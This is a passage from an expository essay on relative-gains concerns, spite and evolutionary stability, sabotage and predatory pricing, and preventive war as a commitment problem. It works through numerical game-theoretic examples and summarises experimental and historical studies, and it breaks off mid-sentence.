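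Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, questioned two other assumptions. He argued that states compare percentage gains, and that the number of states currently grows because existing ones break up. He showed that, under these assumptions, relative gains can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions. For example, if A and B each have an economy of 100 and a trade deal adds 6 to both, then at λ = 1 A gains nothing in relative terms, because both grow by 6%. If B then breaks into two states of 50 and A makes the same deal with one of them, A grows by 6%, its partner by 12% and the other new state by nothing. The other two states still grow by 6% on average, so A has no more reason to make the deal than before, although there are now three states.

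### Spite and natural selection

Natural selection is one possible reason that agents care about relative payoffs. Biologists call an act spiteful when an individual harms itself in order to harm another more, the definition given in *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*. Schaffer (1988) showed in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* that spiteful behaviour can survive selection in a finite population, even though it harms the individual that does it, and that the smaller the population, the more spiteful the stable behaviour is.

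A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a newcomer that plays differently does not outperform those who play it. Suppose that in a population of n, a mutant gives up c to inflict a loss of h on one other member. The others lose h/(n − 1) on average, so the mutant comes out ahead if h/c exceeds n − 1, which is the same as the condition for harm at λ = 1. This means h must be more than 4 times c in a population of five, and more than 999 times c in a population of a thousand. Once everyone behaves this way, everyone is poorer, but an individual that stopped would fall behind because it would save its rivals more on average than it saved itself.

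*Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) links Schaffer's stable strategies in symmetric two-player games to equilibria of a game in which each player's payoff is its original payoff minus the other player's. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no stable action because every action loses to another.

Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's concept to peace settlements. In their model, chance pairs up the members of a population, and each pair contests a prize worth 1. The two rivals face a fixed split that they can accept or reject, and rejection makes a fight more likely. If they fight, both spend resources, and between equally strong rivals each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. For such rivals the model works out as follows:

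| How the rivals decide | Each spends in a fight | Each expects from a fight | Smallest share each accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| To maximise their own payoff | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| By selection, in a population of four | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| By selection, in a population of two | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Selection makes fighting less profitable but also makes the rivals demand more. In the population of two, a fight consumes the whole prize, yet each rival would rather fight than accept 49% of it. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* reports a similar effect when agents can decide whether to compete. Under finite-population stability, they enter more often and exert more effort than in a Nash equilibrium, and they may spend more in total than the prize is worth.

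States rarely die out or reproduce, so the biological argument doesn't apply directly to them. Konrad and Morath point to research suggesting that governments imitate policies that have succeeded elsewhere. If governments copy whichever neighbour is doing best, a policy that harms its user can still spread if it harms the neighbours more. How strongly imitation shapes decisions about war is a separate empirical question.

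### When a concern for rivals raises one's own payoff

An agent that cares about relative payoffs may even earn more in absolute terms than one that doesn't. Suppose that two firms produce the same good at no cost and sell it at a price of 12 minus their total output. If both maximise profit, each produces 4 and earns 16. If A maximises its lead over B instead, it produces 6 whatever B does. B's best response is to cut its output to 3, and A earns 18. The possible profits, with A's first, are:

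| | B maximises profit | B maximises its lead |
|---|---|---|
| **A maximises profit** | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| **A maximises its lead** | 18, 9 | 0, 0 |

A profits because B cuts its output. If B didn't know A's aim and kept producing 4, A would earn 12 and B 8, so A would be ahead of B but worse off than before. If both firms maximise their lead, they each produce 6 and drive the price to zero.

Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, looked for general conditions under which agents who care about relative payoff earn more than their rivals. They define relative payoff as an agent's payoff divided by the average. Some agents in their model value both relative and absolute payoff, while others value only absolute payoff. One of their theorems covers symmetric games in which each agent's return from doing more rises when the other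 does more. With two agents, the one that cares about relative payoff earns strictly more in every equilibrium where the two act differently. If it were behind, it could copy the other's action, which would bring it level and raise its absolute payoff. Since it would gain by switching, the agents could not have been in equilibrium.

The theorem compares two agents in the same game. It does not imply that an agent would earn less if it stopped caring about its rival, although A would in the example above. Koçkesen and colleagues also have results for games in which one agent doing more lowers the other's return, such as competition over output, and they list arms races and the use of common resources among the applications. An earlier draft, *On the Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, notes that in some simple symmetric games the agents who care only about absolute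 payoff do better.

Spite that benefits one agent usually doesn't benefit a group whose members are all equally spiteful. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) examines groups in which everyone puts the same positive or negative weight on the others' payoffs. At stable equilibria, greater altruism never lowers the group's total payoff, so greater spite never raises it. If both firms in the example moved from λ = 0 to λ = 1/2, each would earn 11.52 instead of 16.

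### Experiments

Between 1959 and 1962, Alvin Scodel, J. Sayer Minas and their colleagues paid pairs of subjects according to the outcomes of simple games. In one of these, Game H4, nobody should have had any difficulty cooperating:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **First defects** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other player does, but at least one player defected in 72% of plays. If the players chose independently and were equally likely to defect, each defected about 47% of the time. The experimenters attributed behaviour across their games "in good part" to players trying to maximise the difference between their own payoff and the other player's.

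The λ model can account for this with a fairly small weight. Defecting in H4 always lowers the defector's payoff by 1 and the other player's by 3, so it is the better choice whenever λ exceeds 1/3. For weights between 1/3 and 1, both players would still prefer 4 each to 0 each, so the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Snidal's claim that relative gains matter much less outside that dilemma therefore has exceptions when players can harm each other at little loss to themselves.

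*Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* proposes another motive, a dislike of being behind. In its model, players lose α units of utility for every unit by which the other's payoff exceeds their own, and they gain no utility from being ahead. Such a player would cooperate with someone sure to cooperate, because both would get 4 and neither would be behind. The player defects only if the probability that the other will defect is greater than 1/(2α), which is one half when α = 1. A player with λ above 1/3 would defect even against someone sure to cooperate. The 72% figure is compatible with either motive, but an experiment could distinguish between them by telling subjects the other player's choice in advance.

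Some subjects may also have misunderstood the payoffs or been inattentive. According to the essay, early experiments did not routinely include the comprehension checks and practice rounds that are now standard. If every subject chose at random between the two options, each would defect half the time, and at least one player would defect in 75% of plays. That is close to 72%, so the 72% figure alone is poor evidence of a wish to get ahead.

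According to the essay, the same concern appears in the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. Responders often reject low offers. An agent with weight λ would reject any share below λ/(1 + λ), which is a third of the sum at λ = 1/2. But a responder who wants to punish an unfair proposal or who dislikes being behind would also reject low offers.

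Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald tested people's willingness to destroy money more directly in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001). Participants first acquired unequal sums through betting and through gifts that only some received. They could then pay to destroy one another's money, at prices between 2% and 25% of the amount destroyed, and a majority did. An agent comparing itself only with its victim would pay even the highest price if λ exceeded 1/4. Richer participants lost more, as expected if people were trying to improve their relative position. But many participants, especially disadvantaged ones, also seemed to care whether the others deserved their money, which a single weight on every rival's payoff can't capture.

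*The Psychology of Negative-Sum Competition in Strategic Interactions* (Hsee, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) studies harm that brings the perpetrator a small immediate profit. In the first study, 104 online workers played in anonymous pairs, starting with 100 cents each. Every time a participant typed the code 111222, they gained 1 cent and their partner lost 2. Participants knew the game would last at least 60 seconds, and it ended after 100 seconds. Two participants who each typed the code 50 times would finish with 50 cents each, while two who did nothing would each keep the full 100. Most participants typed the code and incurred substantial losses.

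This experiment is weaker evidence about relative payoffs than the others, because typing the code earns money even for someone who doesn't care about the other person. Hsee and colleagues attribute much of the behaviour to shallow thinking, in which people see the 1 cent and overlook how their partner will react. Retaliation can explain why people continue, but not why anyone starts. People may also be using backward induction, which means reasoning from the end of the game. Typing earns money at the last moment, when the partner can no longer respond. Since both people will type then anyway, they have no reason to hold back just before that, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier moment, back to the start.

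In later studies, participants typed the code less when the experimenters advised them to consider the consequences of their actions, or when they played in separate rounds without time pressure. Hsee and colleagues argue that neither change should affect people who reason backwards from the end. The same is true of people with λ = 1. Each entry adds 3 cents to their lead and mutual restraint is worth nothing to them, so thinking harder would give them no reason to stop.

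## When weakening a rival pays over time

An agent that cares only about its own payoff (λ = 0) may still accept a loss to hurt a rival. If the two will later divide something according to their strength, weakening the rival raises the agent's own share. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game to explain states' concern for relative gains by the constraints they face, whereas earlier writers had generally explained it by what states want. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* compares this with how economists treat firms. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both maximise profit, and they explain the firms' different behaviour by their circumstances.

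Strength can affect shares even if nobody fights. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the theory, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) note that when both sides know the balance of power, each would rather divide the prize in proportion to military strength than go to war. The 0.6 to 0.4 split between A and B is one such division. If A could raise its chance of winning a war to 0.7, it could expect 0.7 of the prize in a peaceful settlement.

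### A contest over many rounds

Suppose A and B share 100 in every round in proportion to their strength. Each has a strength of 10, so each gets 50. A can give up 30 once to cut B's strength to 5. From the next round on, A would get 10/15 of the 100, or 66.7, and B would get 33.3.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on A's discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that A puts on a payoff one round away. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 100 is worth 90 now if it comes next round and 81 if it comes the round after. An extra 16.7 in every round starting with the next is worth 16.7 × δ/(1 − δ) now, which exceeds 30 if δ is above about 0.64.

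The strike only redistributes the 100, so the two agents together lose the 30 that A spends. At δ = 0.9, A gains a net 120 and B loses 150. If only A can strike, B could instead pay A 14 a round from the next round on. These payments would be worth 126 now, so both would prefer them to the strike. Neither would later gain by breaking the agreement, because the remaining payments would always be worth more to A than striking, and B would always lose less by paying than from a strike.

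This assumes that A can't use the money to become stronger. When wealth brings power, paying a rival to stay peaceful may only make it more dangerous. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid off Danish invaders. They add that a series of short-term deals may still avoid war if power changes gradually with wealth and the rival can keep short-term promises.

If there is a third agent, C, also with a strength of 10, each agent gets 33.3 at first. If A cuts B to 5, A and C each get 40 and B gets 20. A gains only 6.7 a round, since half of what B loses goes to C, and A needs a δ above about 0.82 to recover its 30. At δ = 0.9, A would net 30 from the strike and C would gain 60 without giving up anything. As with the sabotage described earlier, each would rather leave the strike to the other, unless they could agree to share the loss of 30. With ten agents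 of equal strength, A would gain only about 0.5 a round and would need a δ above 0.98.

With n equally strong agents, A gains 1/(n − 1) of what B loses. If H is the present value of B's losses and c is what A loses by striking, the strike is worthwhile for A when H/c exceeds n − 1. The same condition applied earlier to an agent with λ = 1 that harms a rival purely to improve its relative position. Selfish agents in such a contest can therefore behave as if they cared about relative position.

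A behaves less like an agent with λ = 1 if some of the harm doesn't benefit A. Suppose the strike also destroyed B's private savings, which A had no prospect of getting. A would ignore this part of B's loss, while that agent would value it in full.

### What makes the harm worthwhile

A profits from weakening B only if the damage lasts. If B recovered its strength after one round, A would gain at most 16.7 for the 30 it gave up. If B recovered after two rounds, A would profit only at a δ above 0.93. Damage may last because the agents are competing for a source of strength. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997) uses the example of territory, since land gained today can increase a state's military capabilities tomorrow.

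Strength also has to bring a larger payoff. Economists often model this by making each agent's share proportional to its strength raised to a power m. When m is 0, strength has no effect, and when m is very large, the stronger agent gets nearly everything. The strike that leaves A twice as strong as B then has these effects:

| m | A's share of 100 after the strike | δ above which the strike pays |
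|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | never |
| 0.5 | 58.6 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.50 |

In Wittenberg's *Predatory equilibria*, agents divide their resources between production and claiming a share of what everyone produces. Wittenberg calls the parameter m the decisiveness of claiming, and suggests that better weapons and better ways to store wealth increase it, while a strong belief in equality reduces it. If two agents are equally rich, productive and good at claiming, each puts a fraction 1/(1 + m) of its resources into production in equilibrium. At m = 1, they therefore produce half of what they could, and neither gets a larger share than the other. Wittenberg finds that many of the worst outcomes occur when agents are evenly matched like this and claiming is very effective.

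Retaliation can make a strike unprofitable even when its effects would otherwise last. Suppose each agent can strike once, and B can respond in the round after A's strike by paying 30 to cut A's strength to 5. Both then have a strength of 5 and share the 100 equally again, so A has paid 30 to gain 16.7 for a single round. B's response is credible because it permanently raises B's share from 33.3 to 50, which outweighs the 30 at any δ above 0.64. Without retaliation, A's strike would also be profitable only above that δ.

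A's strike is therefore most attractive if it also prevents B from responding. But if B has the same option, each has a reason to strike first. Baliga and Sjöström call a related situation the Hobbesian trap, in which an agent that would prefer peace attacks because it fears the other will attack first.

The threat of destruction can also restrain a stronger rival. Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden (2014), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, studied groups whose members chose between producing resources and taking them from others. When players did not interact repeatedly, letting the losers destroy resources could reduce the effort players put into taking and make the groups more efficient, since a winner has less reason to fight for resources that the loser can destroy.

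### Sabotage at work

Competition for a promotion often fits these conditions. Suppose that employees A and B are equally likely to win, and that withholding information B needs would raise A's chance from 50% to 60%. If the risk and effort of withholding it are equivalent to losing 1,000, A gains from the sabotage when the promotion is worth more than 10,000.

Edward Lazear argued in 1989 that firms may benefit from narrowing the pay gap between winners and losers. A wide gap encourages people to work harder but also to undermine one another, which is especially damaging in jobs where colleagues need each other's help.

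Having more candidates weakens the incentive to sabotage a rival, as bystanders do in the contest over 100. If ten equally good candidates compete and A reduces one rival's chance from 10% to 1%, the nine lost percentage points are split among the other nine candidates, including A. A's own chance rises by only one point, so the promotion would have to be worth more than 100,000 to justify the same sabotage.

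Lasting damage and patience matter less here because the sabotage only has to affect B until the employer decides, and the benefit of a promotion lasts much longer than the contest for it. The threat of retaliation is also weak if B never learns who was responsible. But the employer loses B's output and may promote the wrong person.

### Raising rivals' costs and predatory pricing

A firm may not need to be patient if it profits immediately from a competitor's weakness. The two firms described earlier produce at no cost and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. Each produces 4 and earns 16. If A could add 3 to B's cost per unit, B would cut its output to 2 and A would increase its own to 5. The price would rise from 4 to 5, A would earn 25 and B would earn 4. A would therefore pay up to 9 in every round to keep B's costs high.

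Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed such conduct in 1983, calling it raising rivals' costs. A firm might, for example, make it harder for competitors to buy supplies, or lobby for a regulation that costs them more to follow than it costs the firm. The regulation can increase the firm's profit even if it also raises the firm's own costs. If it added 1 to A's unit cost and 4 to B's, A's profit would rise from 16 to 21.8.

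Predatory pricing works differently, because the firm loses money first. It charges so little that its competitor leaves the market, then raises its price to recover its losses. Since the larger firm usually sells more, it may also lose more in the price war. Suppose the war reduces a large firm's profit by 80 a round and a small one's by 20, and the small firm gives up after three rounds. At δ = 0.9, the large firm has lost 217 in present value. If it then earned an extra 40 a round forever, these gains would be worth 292 and the war would have been worthwhile. But if a new competitor ended the gains after five rounds, the gains would be worth only 119.

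Many economists have doubted that predatory pricing is common, because when the predator raises prices to recover its losses, it attracts new firms, which may even buy the bankrupt competitor's equipment cheaply. John McGee argued in 1958 that Standard Oil, the best-known alleged predator, had mostly bought its rivals instead, which was cheaper than a price war. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1993 that anyone who sues over predatory pricing must show that the accused firm had a reasonable prospect of recovering its losses.

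The objection is weaker for a firm that operates in many markets. A price war in one market may discourage competitors from entering the others, where the firm can then recover its losses. This works only if potential competitors believe the firm would start another price war, even though that war might also lose money in its own market.

### Patience can help or harm

Theorists usually expect patience to support cooperation. Suppose the two prisoners face the same dilemma repeatedly. Both stay silent until one confesses, and then both confess forever. With the payoffs given earlier, a prisoner who confesses gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). Staying silent is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more.

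Results known as folk theorems generalise this. When the future matters enough to the players, almost any outcome can typically be an equilibrium (Benoît and Krishna, 1996, *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*). Patient agents can therefore sustain cooperation, though the theorems don't guarantee that they will. In laboratory games based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where chance decided whether each game continued, Dal Bó found that the prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour (*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*).

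These results assume that the victim can punish the offender later. A betrayed prisoner has the same options in the next round, but an agent that has lost half its strength may have fewer. In the extreme case one agent can eliminate the other, and *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* points out that the game is then no longer a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Patient agents care more about future punishment, but they also place more value on a permanent advantage.

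In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) built a model of conflict in which agents who valued the future more wasted more resources. Agents also wasted more when they started with more resources, when those resources could grow faster, and when conflict was more effective.

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) extended this line of work to rivals who can negotiate. In each round, two agents pay for arms and then either divide a prize or fight over it. A fight destroys part of that round's prize and eliminates the loser, so the winner gets every later prize without arming. The agents can pay each other but can't make binding agreements to disarm.

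Suppose that A and B contest a prize worth 1 in every round, that a fight destroys 0.2 of the first one, and that each spends 0.05 a round on arms. Fighting costs them 0.2 together but saves them 0.1 in every later round. The saving is larger if

0.1 × δ/(1 − δ) > 0.2,

which is true when δ is above 2/3. At that point no settlement under continued arming gives both agents as much as they expect from fighting. A's chance of winning doesn't affect the threshold, because the agents can adjust the settlement to match it.

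The agents could still gain from cooperation if we count outcomes they can't reach by themselves. Both would do better if they disarmed and divided every prize, but each would then have a reason to rearm secretly. In this model, a commitment problem causes the fight even though neither agent expects its power to decline.

Patience has a stronger effect when agents choose how much to arm, because an agent that values future winnings gains more from being strong. In a version of the model where a fight destroys half of one round's prize, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles what each agent spends on arms. If a fight destroys only 0.2 of the prize and m = 1, the agents fight at any δ above about 0.26.

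The assumption that rivals can't limit arms at all may be too pessimistic. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) presents a model in which states arm partly to get their way in disputes. They can cooperate by limiting this competition, but only up to a point set by what Fearon calls a war constraint.

McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each pair competed for 100 points a round, with arms costing each player 30. If both chose to split the prize, each got 20 points in every round. If either chose to fight, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in that round and 100 in every later one, while the loser lost 30 points and then got nothing. Players chose once per match, knowing the probability that each round would be followed by another. This probability acts like a discount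 factor.

| Probability of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from fighting | Players who chose to fight | Matches in which both chose to split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Dal Bó had used these same three probabilities, but here a longer expected future had the opposite effect. Fighting became much more common once the probability passed the predicted threshold of 1/3. Fighting hardly increased between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75, although its average advantage rose from 15 points to 75. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some players may have been reluctant to take risks.

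The experiment shows that most people will gamble on eliminating a rival when the expected reward is large enough. It is weaker evidence about whether real rivals face such a choice, because the rules fixed the cost of arms, prevented disarmament and removed every loser permanently. The players also had no conflict of interest before the draw, since both expected the same number of points from either choice.

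Repeated interaction can encourage cooperation when the losers remain in the game. Lacomba and colleagues found that players put much less effort into appropriation when they interacted repeatedly, because some groups learned to avoid fighting altogether, many of them only after substantial conflict. To reach peace, players first had to make themselves vulnerable and give up the chance to take a defeated opponent's resources.

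Expected revenge may also discourage the first attack. *The Costs of Conflict*, which describes an experiment based on McBride and Skaperdas's, cites Amegashie and Runkel's argument that conflict is less attractive if it will lead to damaging revenge later. Revenge was impossible in McBride and Skaperdas's own experiment because the loser had no further moves.

McBride and Skaperdas think the hope of a lasting advantage may help explain why the sides in long civil wars keep fighting. They argue that misjudgement is an incomplete explanation, because civil wars since 1945 have lasted more than seven years on average, by which time each side should have a good idea of the other's strength. But leaders may also continue a war because they fear being punished for losing it, or because they profit from it personally.

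### How a growing prize can end cooperation

Agents can also reach a permanent conflict without weakening or eliminating anyone. *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict* (Delgado-Vega and Lee, 2024) studies two agents who own shares of a common pie. In every round, each agent either adds a fixed amount to the pie or tries to grab a larger share. If only one agent grabs, it takes a fixed fraction of the pie from the other. If both grab, nothing changes. Each agent's payoff in a round is its share of the pie at the end of that round.

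Suppose A and B start with equal shares of a pie of size P, each contribution adds 1 to the pie, and each successful grab moves 1/8 of it to the grabber. If B contributes, A gets (P + 2)/2 by contributing too, or 5(P + 1)/8 by grabbing, so grabbing is better when P exceeds 3. If B grabs, A gets 3(P + 1)/8 by contributing or P/2 by grabbing, so grabbing is again better when P exceeds 3.

If the pie starts at 0.5, both agents contribute for two rounds and it grows to 2.5 and then to 4.5. They then face these payoffs in the next round, with A's first:

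| | B contributes | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 3.25, 3.25 | 2.06, 3.44 |
| **A grabs** | 3.44, 2.06 | 2.25, 2.25 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both agents grab, the pie stays at 4.5 forever, and each gets 2.25 a round. They behave as they would in a purely competitive game, but their interests partly align, since each would get 3.25 in the next round if both contributed.

Delgado-Vega and Lee prove that the fear of losing the other's contributions can't keep both agents contributing forever, however patient they are. Take a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and a pie of 100. If both agents contributed forever, their payoffs would have a combined present value of 1,200. But either agent could grab once, get 5/8 of a pie of 101, and defend that share in every later round, which would be worth about 631. Both would keep contributing only if each expected at least 631 from doing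 so, and together that is more than the 1,200 available.

More patient agents could get past this size, but at any discount factor, growth must eventually stop. The benefit of grabbing an eighth of the pie rises as the pie grows, while the benefit of future growth doesn't depend on the pie's current size.

The agents can then reason backwards from that limit. Just before the pie reaches it, both know that the division and size they produce in the next round will last forever. Patience multiplies the value of every option equally, so each agent grabs, as it would if only the next round mattered. The limit therefore moves down to a smaller pie, where the same reasoning applies. It stops at a pie of 3, because below that size even an agent that ignores the future does better by contributing.

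Unequal shares can prolong growth. An agent with a small share gets little from a larger pie, so it starts grabbing first, while the agent with the large share keeps contributing. If the agents split a pie of 3.5 equally, neither contributes. If A owns 7/8 of it, A contributes for two rounds while B grabs. The pie grows to 5.5, A's share falls to 5/8, and A then starts grabbing too. Both agents end up with a higher payoff per round than at the start, but B gains far more.

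The result depends on several assumptions about growth and conflict:

- Each contribution adds a constant or decreasing amount to the pie. If contributions instead increase it by a sufficiently high percentage, growth may continue indefinitely.
- The fraction that an agent can grab doesn't shrink too quickly as the pie grows. The result still holds if this fraction falls in proportion to 1/√P, because the amount an agent can grab continues to rise.
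- Mutual grabbing destroys little or none of the pie. If it destroyed enough, patient agents could punish a grab severely and the pie might keep growing.

Delgado-Vega and Lee also show that growth still stops if one agent is more patient than the other, or if the pie has a maximum size. In a simple example, growth stops even when agents can divide their effort between contributing and defending their share.

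In the basic model, retaliation is weak because an agent that grabs keeps its gain permanently, and the worst the other can do is stop contributing. Courts, contracts or other institutions that limit how much an agent can take would let the pie grow. Once the agents are stuck in mutual grabbing, both may benefit from such limits.

As evidence, Delgado-Vega and Lee cite studies of protest movements, where more money and members often seem to bring more infighting. Balser's 1997 case study describes how new resources in 1961 set off a serious conflict within the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, an American civil rights organisation. A study of peace, women's and environmental groups in New York State between 1960 and 1986 found that groups used more competitive tactics when resources were plentiful, contrary to its hypothesis.

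They also point to advertising. Between 1914 and 1940, while the market was growing rapidly, American cigarette companies mostly ran advertisements that increased demand for cigarettes in general, but by the 1960s they were trying to take one another's customers. This shift fits the model, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Once most potential smokers already smoked, advertising could attract few new ones, so companies had less to gain from trying to expand the market, whatever its size. Fast-food chains likewise turned to combative advertising in the early 1980s, when their industry's growth had slowed. To separate the two explanations, we would need cases in which a market became large while it was still easy to expand.

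## Attacking before a rival grows stronger

An agent may attack a rival to stop it from becoming stronger, which is called a preventive attack. Suppose A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but B's army is growing and A expects to be weaker soon. A may attack now even though both would do better to agree on a division and keep to it, and even if both know exactly how strong each side is and will become.

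Fearon distinguishes preventive war from wars in which one side misjudges the other. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought an immediate attack had a fifty-fifty chance of success. The Japanese knew more about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe their claims, and Japan could have ruined its war plans by revealing them. Better information might have prevented that war, but it would not stop a preventive attack, which happens because the rising side can't commit to keep sharing once it is strong.

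### Why the rising side's promise is not enough

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) calculates how much power has to shift before bargaining fails. In the model, a new prize worth 1 arrives in every round, and two states either divide it or fight. The winner of a fight gets every prize from then on, but the war reduces the value of each one by a fraction d.

Let d = 0.2 and δ = 0.95. A prize of 1 in every round, starting now, then has a present value of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If A and B fight now, A expects 0.6 × 0.8 × 20 = 9.6 and B expects 0.4 × 0.8 × 20 = 6.4. Dividing every prize equally would give them 10 each, which both prefer to fighting.

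Now suppose B's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.7 in the next round and stay there. From then on, B can expect the equivalent of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a round from fighting, so it will no longer accept half. A can count on at most 0.44 a round. The best that B can credibly offer is therefore the whole of the present prize and 0.44 of each later one, which is worth

1 + 0.95 × 0.44 × 20 = 9.36.

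A gets 9.6 by fighting now, so it attacks. B expects only 6.4 from the fight and would promise A more to avoid it, but A knows that B would later break the promise.

If B's chance will rise only to 0.6, B can later demand at most 0.48 a round. A can then get up to 1 + 0.95 × 0.52 × 20 = 10.88 by waiting, so the two can avoid war.

Powell's general condition uses three quantities:

- V is the present value of all the prizes if nobody fights, which is 20 here.
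- M_A(t) and M_B(t) are the payoffs that A and B can secure by force in round t.
- M_B(t + 1) is the payoff that B will be able to secure by force one round later.

B can give A at most the present prize, worth 1, plus whatever B can't secure by force from the next round on. A therefore fights if

M_A(t) > 1 + δ[V − M_B(t + 1)].

Since V = 1 + δV, we can rearrange this as

δM_B(t + 1) − M_B(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

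The left side is the shift in power, measured by how much more B can secure by force if it waits a round. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the amount left over in peace after each agent receives what it could get by fighting. Bargaining fails when the shift in a single round exceeds the surplus.

| | B's chance rises by 0.3 | B's chance rises by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's payoff from fighting now | 9.6 | 9.6 |
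| A's highest payoff from waiting | 9.36 | 10.88 |
| Shift in power | 4.24 | 2.72 |
| Bargaining surplus | 4 | 4 |

The condition applies to any wasteful way of locking in an advantage. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars, and politicians who make a policy inefficient so that their successors can't change it.

### Size, speed and bargaining power

When the agents are very patient, the condition simplifies, and A attacks if B's chance of winning will rise by more than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 here. If the agents are less patient, it takes a larger rise to make A attack, because A puts more weight on the whole prize that B can hand over immediately. For example, A attacks ahead of a rise of 0.3 only if δ is above about 0.93.

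The shift also has to be fast for A to attack. Suppose B's chance rises by the same 0.3, but in two steps of 0.15. B can then give A the whole prize for two rounds before reaching full strength. This makes waiting worth up to 9.89 to A, so A no longer attacks.

These figures assume that A makes the offers and so keeps the surplus from peace. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands and leaves the declining one with just enough to prevent a fight. If B made the demands in the example, A would attack ahead of any rise above about 0.03. Fearon notes that the declining side has a commitment problem too. If A could commit to fighting later rather than accepting larger demands, B's growing strength would not improve its bargaining position, and A would have no need to attack now.

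### Preventive war in history

Fearon argues that the declining state, A, fears the peace it will have to accept once B is stronger. A need not fear that B will attack. He interprets the war over Kuwait this way. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it could have exploited American dependence on oil.

Fearon considers preventive motives more common than the fear of a surprise attack. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Taylor's judgement depends partly on what leaders said about their motives, and a government that wants a war for other reasons may still say that waiting would be dangerous.

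Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan were weak, rising states when they went to war in the Second World War. The models of Fearon and Powell predict instead that rising states will keep the peace, since they gain by waiting.

A state can be rising and still expect to decline later. According to Powell, Hitler said in November 1937 that Germany's relative strength would peak between 1943 and 1945, and that he would act by then. This explains why he set a deadline but not why he invaded Poland in 1939, several years before it. Powell attributes the timing to Hitler's belief that Britain would back down, as it had over Czechoslovakia.

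Misjudgement therefore helps explain why war came in 1939, but Powell doubts that better information would have prevented it for good. Britain still refused to make terms after France fell in 1940, and Hitler attacked Britain because it refused. British leaders had become more certain that they could not satisfy him. If uncertainty alone had caused the war, learning more about the enemy should have made a settlement easier.

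### When keeping the peace shifts power

Power can also shift because an agent chooses not to attack. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first, but only 0.45 if B did. A will hold back only if it receives at least 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 of each prize, and B only if it receives at least 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44. These shares add up to 1.04, so no division satisfies both. If A's chances were 0.7 and 0.5, the required shares would be 0.56 and 0.4, which leaves a narrow range for agreement.

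As Powell explains, an agent that holds back gives its rival the opportunity to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. If the agents are very patient, peace is again ruled out only if A's chance of winning when it strikes first exceeds its chance when its rival does by more than d/(1 − d). Both agents would still prefer an enforceable agreement to fighting, since they can't both strike first.

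Fearon compares states that would each gain by striking first to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. He doubts that this problem alone has often caused wars. European leaders in 1914 apparently believed that striking first brought a great advantage, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of possible agreements and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

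A concession can have a similar effect if it makes the rival stronger. Powell gives the examples of Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. Each such concession invites further demands, but Fearon showed in later work that this doesn't lead to war if military strength changes smoothly with territory. B can then demand land in pieces too small for A to prefer fighting, and A may lose a great deal of land without a war.

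The danger comes from concessions that change the balance of power abruptly, such as giving up a mountain pass. Suppose B is dissatisfied with the present border, and its chance of winning a war would jump if it gained the pass. Powell shows that if the agents are patient enough, any jump can lead to war when B makes the demands. If A makes the offers, the jump must exceed d/(1 − d), so a pass that raised B's chance from 0.4 to 0.7 would be worth fighting over, but one that raised it to 0.6 would not.

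Peace may also weaken a government at home. Consider a single prize, and suppose that whichever faction governs A keeps 80% of what A gets and gives the other faction 20%. The governing faction has a 50% chance of staying in power if A settles, and a 90% chance if A fights and wins. Its expected payoff from war is

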